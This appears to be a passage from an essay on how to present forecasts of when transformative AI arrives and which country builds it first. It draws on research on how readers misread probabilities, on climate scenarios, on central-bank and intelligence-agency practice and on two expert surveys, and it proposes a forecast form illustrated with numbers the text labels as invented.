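Ord's essay on broad timelines argues that a single year is a poor summary of a forecast, even when everyone knows whether it is the mode or the median. Ord's example is an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI would be as good as top experts. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as something like three to five years. A policymaker who had seen the whole distribution might instead conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, which Ord considers an exaggeration but a better summary than "four years".

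A single year also gives critics an obvious date to declare the forecast wrong. Ord expects some critics to do this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, people may dismiss the authors and others who worry about AI, even though the authors' medians were later.

Ord also suspects that some disagreements about timelines come from people emphasising different parts of similar distributions. One person may stress that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and another that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years, though both statements are consistent with Ord's own distribution.

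The spread of possible arrival dates matters because the US's chances of winning the race depend on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose two forecasters both have a median in 2030. One gives a 45% chance of arrival before January 2029 and a 40% chance of arrival after January 2033, while the other gives 30% and 10%. Both would report 2030, but the first gives four times the probability to a late race, in which a lead in chips may no longer help.

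It is hard to find a summary that people will understand. One reader of the essay said that friends without a statistical background couldn't follow distributions. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do with admission test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people more than two. Nobody in the discussion had tested any of these versions on readers.

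### How readers interpret words and percentages

Experiments on other subjects show that readers can misunderstand even an accurate report. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Volunteers who read sentences from its reports typically gave figures closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

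Numbers also confuse readers. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected vote share, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. In the versions most favourable to the candidate, the same polls gave an expected vote share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning.

Participants who read the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average. Those who read the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Across the whole experiment, 38% of participants gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning. Showing people both figures helped only a little, since 34% of them still gave the same number, compared with 40% of the others.

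Readers of a race forecast could similarly mistake a high chance of finishing first for a large lead. In the earlier example, where the lead changes randomly from year to year, an American lead of only seven months gave the US a 92% chance of still being ahead a year later.

Participants who saw the 87% chance also put the candidate's likelihood of winning at only 70% on average. Westwood and colleagues point out that election forecasters often underestimate the errors in polls, so readers have some reason to move an extreme forecast towards 50%, and those who do so haven't necessarily misunderstood it. The same could be true of readers who discount a confident forecast about AI.

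In a second experiment, the way a forecast was presented affected whether people voted. Each of 1,171 participants joined a team in a simulated election and could pay $1 to vote. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Moving a team's chance of winning 20 percentage points away from 50% lowered the share who voted by 3.4 percentage points. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

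Readers can misinterpret the word "if" itself. In *Conditionals and Conditional Probability* (2003), Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over asked people to judge how likely statements about cards were to be true, such as "if the card is yellow, then it has a circle on it". Suppose that 10 cards in a pack of 100 are yellow, and 9 of those have a circle. The probability of a circle given a yellow card is 90%, while the probability of drawing a yellow card with a circle is 9%. Many participants judged such statements by the first kind of probability, but a substantial minority used the second, as though "if" meant "and".

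A reader who takes "if" for "and" could misunderstand even a race forecast that states its condition clearly. The first forecaster in the gentler race table gives a 90% chance that the US will be first if transformative AI arrives before January 2029, and a 25% chance that it will arrive by then and the US will be first. This reader would think the 90% was the chance of both.

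## How to write a race forecast so that its parts can be read separately

A race forecaster can borrow from climate scientists, central bankers and intelligence analysts, who also publish forecasts that depend on uncertain conditions. They have argued for decades about how to present those conditions.

### Emissions pathways and interest rates

How much the planet warms this century depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so climate scientists project warming separately for several emissions pathways. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 pathways. The researchers who built them treated all 40 as equally sound and declined to say which were more likely.

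The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that fighting global warming requires knowing how likely it is, and that officials would have to supply their own probabilities if the experts gave none. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the pathways, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, while the future of society happens only once. They feared that expert guesses would hide the uncertainty.

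The same argument would rule out any probability about the AI race, which also happens only once. Leaving out the weights also doesn't stop readers from supplying their own. Suppose a forecaster published only the US's chances in the four windows of the gentler race table, 90%, 75%, 60% and 50%. A reader who treated the windows as equally likely would get 69% overall, whether the forecaster's own total was 71% or 59%.

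In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith added a psychological objection to the pathways, each of which came with a detailed storyline. They argued that such storylines make people overconfident, because a vivid story makes it harder to think of other routes to the same emissions. The forecasters in Istanbul made a similar mistake about Poland.

Some conclusions hold in every scenario considered, so a forecaster can state them without saying how likely each scenario is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes a study of three pathways on which carbon dioxide levels off at different concentrations. None of the three would prevent widespread bleaching of coral reefs in 2100, so the finding doesn't depend on how likely each pathway is. Similarly, a forecaster who considers the US the favourite in every arrival window can say so without giving a timeline.

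Weights also matter less when the reader chooses the pathway. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, compared pathways by how likely each was to lead to dangerous warming. A government deciding how far to cut emissions needs that comparison more than a forecast of its own decision. A forecast of the AI race should give probabilities for the arrival date, because nobody chooses it, and separate figures for different export control policies, because governments choose those.

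Central banks' inflation forecasts depend on interest rates that the banks set themselves. The Bank of England's main forecast has traditionally assumed that its rate will follow the path financial markets expect, and that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, pointed out that this forecast isn't necessarily what the Bank's rate-setting committee expects, since its members may disagree with the markets or doubt the government's plans. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank warn readers clearly when it doesn't believe an assumption, and that it publish selected alternative scenarios.

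In its response, the Bank of England (2024) accepted that its assumptions don't always match what committee members consider most likely. The advantage of these assumptions is that nobody can mistake them for a path the committee endorses. A race forecaster can have equally good reasons to assume no deliberate slowdown, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, but readers then need to know how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is.

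In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank of England replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation peaks a little above 3.5% in the two milder scenarios and above 6% in the most severe. The overview states the assumed path of interest rates next to these figures, which is good practice. But it gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so readers can't tell how much inflation to expect, which is the problem Schneider complained about.

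Stating assumptions also helps people learn from a failed forecast. In 2022 British inflation rose far above what the Bank of England had forecast in August 2021. *Central reservations*, a speech by Taylor, a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, shows how much of the error came from wrong assumptions. The Bank's economists calculated this by rerunning their 2021 models with the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and fiscal policy. A race forecaster who had written down a probability under each US export policy could do something similar by looking up the figure for the policy that the US adopted.

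### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bars US intelligence agencies from writing sentences that, like Hazell's, can mix a likelihood with a level of confidence.

Analysts who express likelihood in words must use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They can also state how confident they are in a judgement, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it, but must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also state the assumptions that a judgement depends on, explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their minds.

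According to NIU (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University, the rule arose because senior officials had complained that they couldn't follow assessments that combined likelihood with confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to separate the two in the President's daily briefing and some other products, and the directive extended the rule two years later.

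The confusion continued because the agencies had never agreed on what confidence measured. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made or how hard the question was. A forecaster who puts confidence in its own sentence therefore also has to say what confidence means.

The paper uses an invented example to show how likelihood and confidence are connected. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence in that judgement, but it makes no sense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and express low confidence.

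A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more. Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that better evidence would lower their probability of an invasion to 50%. Even if they would otherwise become certain of an invasion, their probability today can't be higher than 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100%, or 90%. Likewise, a race forecaster who gives the US a 97% chance and adds that the evidence is thin should lower the 97%.

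### Two surveys about who will control advanced AI

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy answered carefully defined questions. The main question was whether a project led by the US government would be the first to build AI that makes leading AI research teams ten times as fast.

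In principle, judges could test for this by comparing ten weeks of unaided research with one week of research using the AI, without knowing which was which. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. A system counted as American if Americans made the main decisions or an American organisation owned the resulting intellectual property, even if the data centres were abroad.

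The average answer was 34%. The participants also estimated the chances of five routes to a government-led project:

| Route | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
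| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |
| Any government-led project | 34% |

For seven of the 11 participants, the figures for the five routes added up exactly to their overall figure. Three others were off by one percentage point and one by eight. The British intelligence analysts had done much worse. But the workshop's participants also gave an overall figure, and they may have adjusted the parts to match it.

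The participants then assumed that a government-led project had succeeded, and gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance of a government-led project under military or intelligence control, though this is only approximate because both figures are averages.

All these figures assume that the first such system is American and arrives by the end of 2035. The executive summary states this condition for the 34%, but the abstract omits it, so someone who reads only the abstract might think the 34% already allows for China being first or for the system taking until 2050. If the condition has a 60% chance of being met, the probability of an American government project winning by 2035 is about 20%. The workshop didn't estimate how likely the condition was, so its results can't be used to forecast whether the US will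 beat China.

Conditions are easy to miss, even for attentive readers. Several participants at first overlooked the condition on the 46% question, which made their early answers invalid.

The second survey had many more respondents but is harder to interpret. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses to a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran between April and June 2026. Respondents used a slider to predict how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035, from 0 (only two or three actors could build it) to 100 (dozens could). About 46% expected concentration and 54% expected the technology to spread.

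The 54% is a share of respondents, like the panel votes that the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as probabilities. It is compatible with very different average probabilities. If everyone in the majority gave the spread of frontier AI a 60% chance and everyone else gave it 10%, the average would be 37%. If the two groups gave it 95% and 45%, the average would be 72%.

The position of the slider is ambiguous too. A score of 70 could mean a world with perhaps 20 capable actors, or 70% confidence that there will be dozens. Only 10% of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about where AI is heading or only about what counts as spreading, and the survey provides no way to tell which.

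A second slider, about international rules for AI, ran from 0 (fully coherent) to 100 (fully fragmented). The article reverses the scale, so its average score of 32 indicates little coherence. A reader who interpreted that score using the original question would wrongly conclude that experts expect fairly coherent rules.

The survey doesn't show who will lead, because "two or three actors" could mean the US and China, or three companies in California. It does show how experts think certain events would affect how concentrated frontier AI is. For example, 53% thought that a conflict between the US and China would concentrate it among fewer actors. These answers are a kind of conditional forecast, but they give only the direction of the effect, not its size or the probability of the conflict.

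The overall split also depends on who answered. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, who made up 41% of those who gave their age. The Council recruited its own members and those of partner institutions, and Brandt and Segal acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent the general population. The workshop's eleven people are also too few to represent expert opinion, but readers can tell what its 34% means and disagree with it, while more respondents would not make the slider's numbers clearer.

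### A form for race forecasts

When a forecaster leaves out details, critics have to supply them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, tries to make this forecast testable. The author had to infer which kinds of work the AI would be able to automate, and chose to count the forecast as wrong if no such AI existed by July 2027.

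Anthropic hadn't given a probability either. Some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others like a substantial chance of perhaps 25% or more, so the critic settled on about 50%. The critic's own estimate was 6%. The size of the disagreement is uncertain, because the 50% is a guess about what Anthropic meant and both numbers depend on a threshold that the critic had to make precise.

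A race forecaster can save readers this work by filling in the following entries, in this order:

1. The event, the threshold for transformative AI, and what counts as being first.
2. Arrival windows and the probability of each, including "never". These add up to 100%.
3. The chance of each leader in each window, including "other country" and "no clear leader". These add up to 100% in every window except "never", where there is no leader.
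4. The overall chance of each leader, calculated from the second and third entries.
5. The policies that the forecast assumes or averages over.
6. The forecaster's confidence in the figures, in a separate sentence.
7. What would change each figure, and by how much.

The total comes after the windows because stating it first could anchor the other estimates. If the calculated total differs from the forecaster's gut estimate, they should look for the entry that is wrong, and publish both numbers if they can't find it.

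### Hazell's claim in the new form

The version below is dated December 2026. The numbers are invented, and Hazell might disagree with all of them. The time windows use Hazell's boundary for "short(ish)" timelines, roughly the end of 2037.

The event is the arrival of AI that can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for more than half of all wages in 2016. This is one of Karnofsky's criteria for transformative AI. As in the workshop, a system is American if Americans make the main decisions about it or an American organisation owns it, and the same rule applies to other countries. There is no clear leader if two countries reach the threshold within three months of each other, or if they build the system together.

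| Arrival window | Probability of arrival then | US first | China first | Other country first | No clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 30% | 85% | 7% | 2% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2033 | 25% | 75% | 15% | 3% | 7% |
| 2034 to 2037 | 15% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 2038 or later | 25% | 50% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Never | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| Overall | 100% | 66% | 17% | 4% | 8% |

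The four overall chances add up to 95%, and the remaining 5% is the chance that nobody ever builds transformative AI. "Much more likely" means that the US is almost four times as likely as China to be first. The US has a 76% chance of being first if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2037 and a 50% chance if it arrives later, so "especially" refers to a difference of 26 percentage points.

The figures allow for deliberate slowdowns and for changes in export controls. For example, the 60% for 2034 to 2037 is a weighted average of the US's chance of being first if it has enforced strict controls (75%) and if it hasn't (55%), with a 25% chance that it will have. Enforcement may also be a sign of other things that affect the US's chance, so the gap between 75% and 55% doesn't measure how much strict controls would help.

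The forecaster can state confidence as the workshop's participants did. They imagined a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain that ideal forecaster's answer. Their average range around the 34% was 11% to 61%. Here the range for the US's chance might be 70% to 95% in the first window and 20% to 75% in the last, which is much wider because there is so little evidence about the 2040s.

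The last entry lists what would change the figures. If AI companies still depend on human researchers for most of their progress at the end of 2028, the forecaster will move at least 15 points from the first arrival window to the later ones. The forecaster also gives a 20% chance that China will mass-produce advanced chips without foreign equipment by 2031. If that happens, they will lower the US's chance in the 2034 to 2037 window from 60% to 40%. If it doesn't, they will raise it to 65%. A full form would have an entry like this for every window.

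Journalists won't print the table, so the forecaster should also write a version for them:

> The US has a 66% chance of being the first country to build AI that can do most paid work for the same cost as human workers, and China has a 17% chance. There is a 70% chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2037. The US chance of being first is 76% if it arrives by then and 50% if it arrives later.

The first sentence is unconditional because headline writers often drop conditions. It still represents the forecast accurately if an editor cuts everything after it. The second sentence gives the chance of early arrival, so readers can see that the 76% doesn't include it. It also covers late arrival, which Hazell's bullet didn't state. Both sentences leave out the forecaster's confidence and the word "likely". "Most paid work" is looser than the full definition, so the published version needs a link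 to the form.

### False precision

Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry applies to a table with 16 chances of winning, because nobody can tell an 85% chance of leading in 2029 from an 82% chance. Forecasters can address this by rounding the larger figures to the nearest five points, as the table does, and checking how much the total depends on them. The smallest figures need finer steps, since rounding 2% to zero or 5% would change its meaning.

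Suppose each of the US's four chances is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of ten points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

10 × √(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.25²) = 4.9 points.

The errors partly cancel, so the total is more stable than the entries. But if a forecaster is too optimistic about the US by ten points in every window, the total will be 9.5 points too high. Timing errors matter less here. Moving ten points of probability from the first window to "2038 or later" lowers the total by only 3.5 points.

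Replacing the percentages with words would avoid the appearance of precision, but it would also hide almost everything the table was meant to show. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" covers 66% overall, 76% for an early race and 60% for the window from 2034 to 2037.

### Accuracy and effort

Experiments give mixed results on whether breaking up a forecast makes it more accurate. The workshop's organisers cite Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* for the view that it can. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found that breaking an estimate into parts and multiplying them helped when people were estimating very large and unfamiliar quantities, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. In Potash's tests, breaking up a question helped only some of the AI models.

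A probability of 66% isn't an extreme quantity, and most of the parts are at least as hard to judge as the whole, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the form to make the total much more accurate. Its main benefit is that a reader who disagrees with one entry can change it and keep the rest.

The form also takes time to fill in. When Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England, some of its staff worried that producing alternative scenarios would take them away from the main forecast. Bernanke thought the insights would justify the work, but advised the Bank to choose a few useful scenarios early on. The full race form contains 21 probabilities. The forecaster chooses 16 of them, and the other five follow because the totals must be 100%. That is a reasonable amount of work for a research organisation, but too much detail for one bullet point in a blog post.

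A blogger could instead give three numbers: a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2037, a 76% chance that the US is first if it does, and a 42% chance that the US is first if it doesn't. The last figure is below 50% because it also covers the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Together, the three numbers give the same total, a 66% chance that the US is first.

### Keeping readers

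Bernanke warned that too many scenarios could confuse the public. The Bank's experience with fan charts, which show a widening range of possible outcomes around a central forecast, supports the warning. The Bank had published them for years, but Bernanke found that they got little attention from the public, and he recommended dropping them. The Bank agreed that they hadn't told the public about risks effectively.

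The same thing could easily happen to a race table, which is a reason to put the two sentences first and the table after them, where critics, other forecasters and careful journalists can find it. Readers can then correct a misquotation of the forecast by pointing to a particular cell.

Even with the two sentences, some readers will probably take the 76% for the US's overall chance. In the election experiment by Westwood and colleagues, showing people both a vote share and a chance of winning did little to stop them confusing the two. Before publishing, forecasters could check how common the mistake is by showing the two sentences to a few dozen people and asking for three numbers: the US's chance overall, its chance if the technology arrives in 2045, and the chance that the technology arrives by the end of 2037 and the US is first. The correct answers are 66%, 50% and 53%. Only the last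 requires any arithmetic, so if many people get the first two wrong, the wording needs more work.
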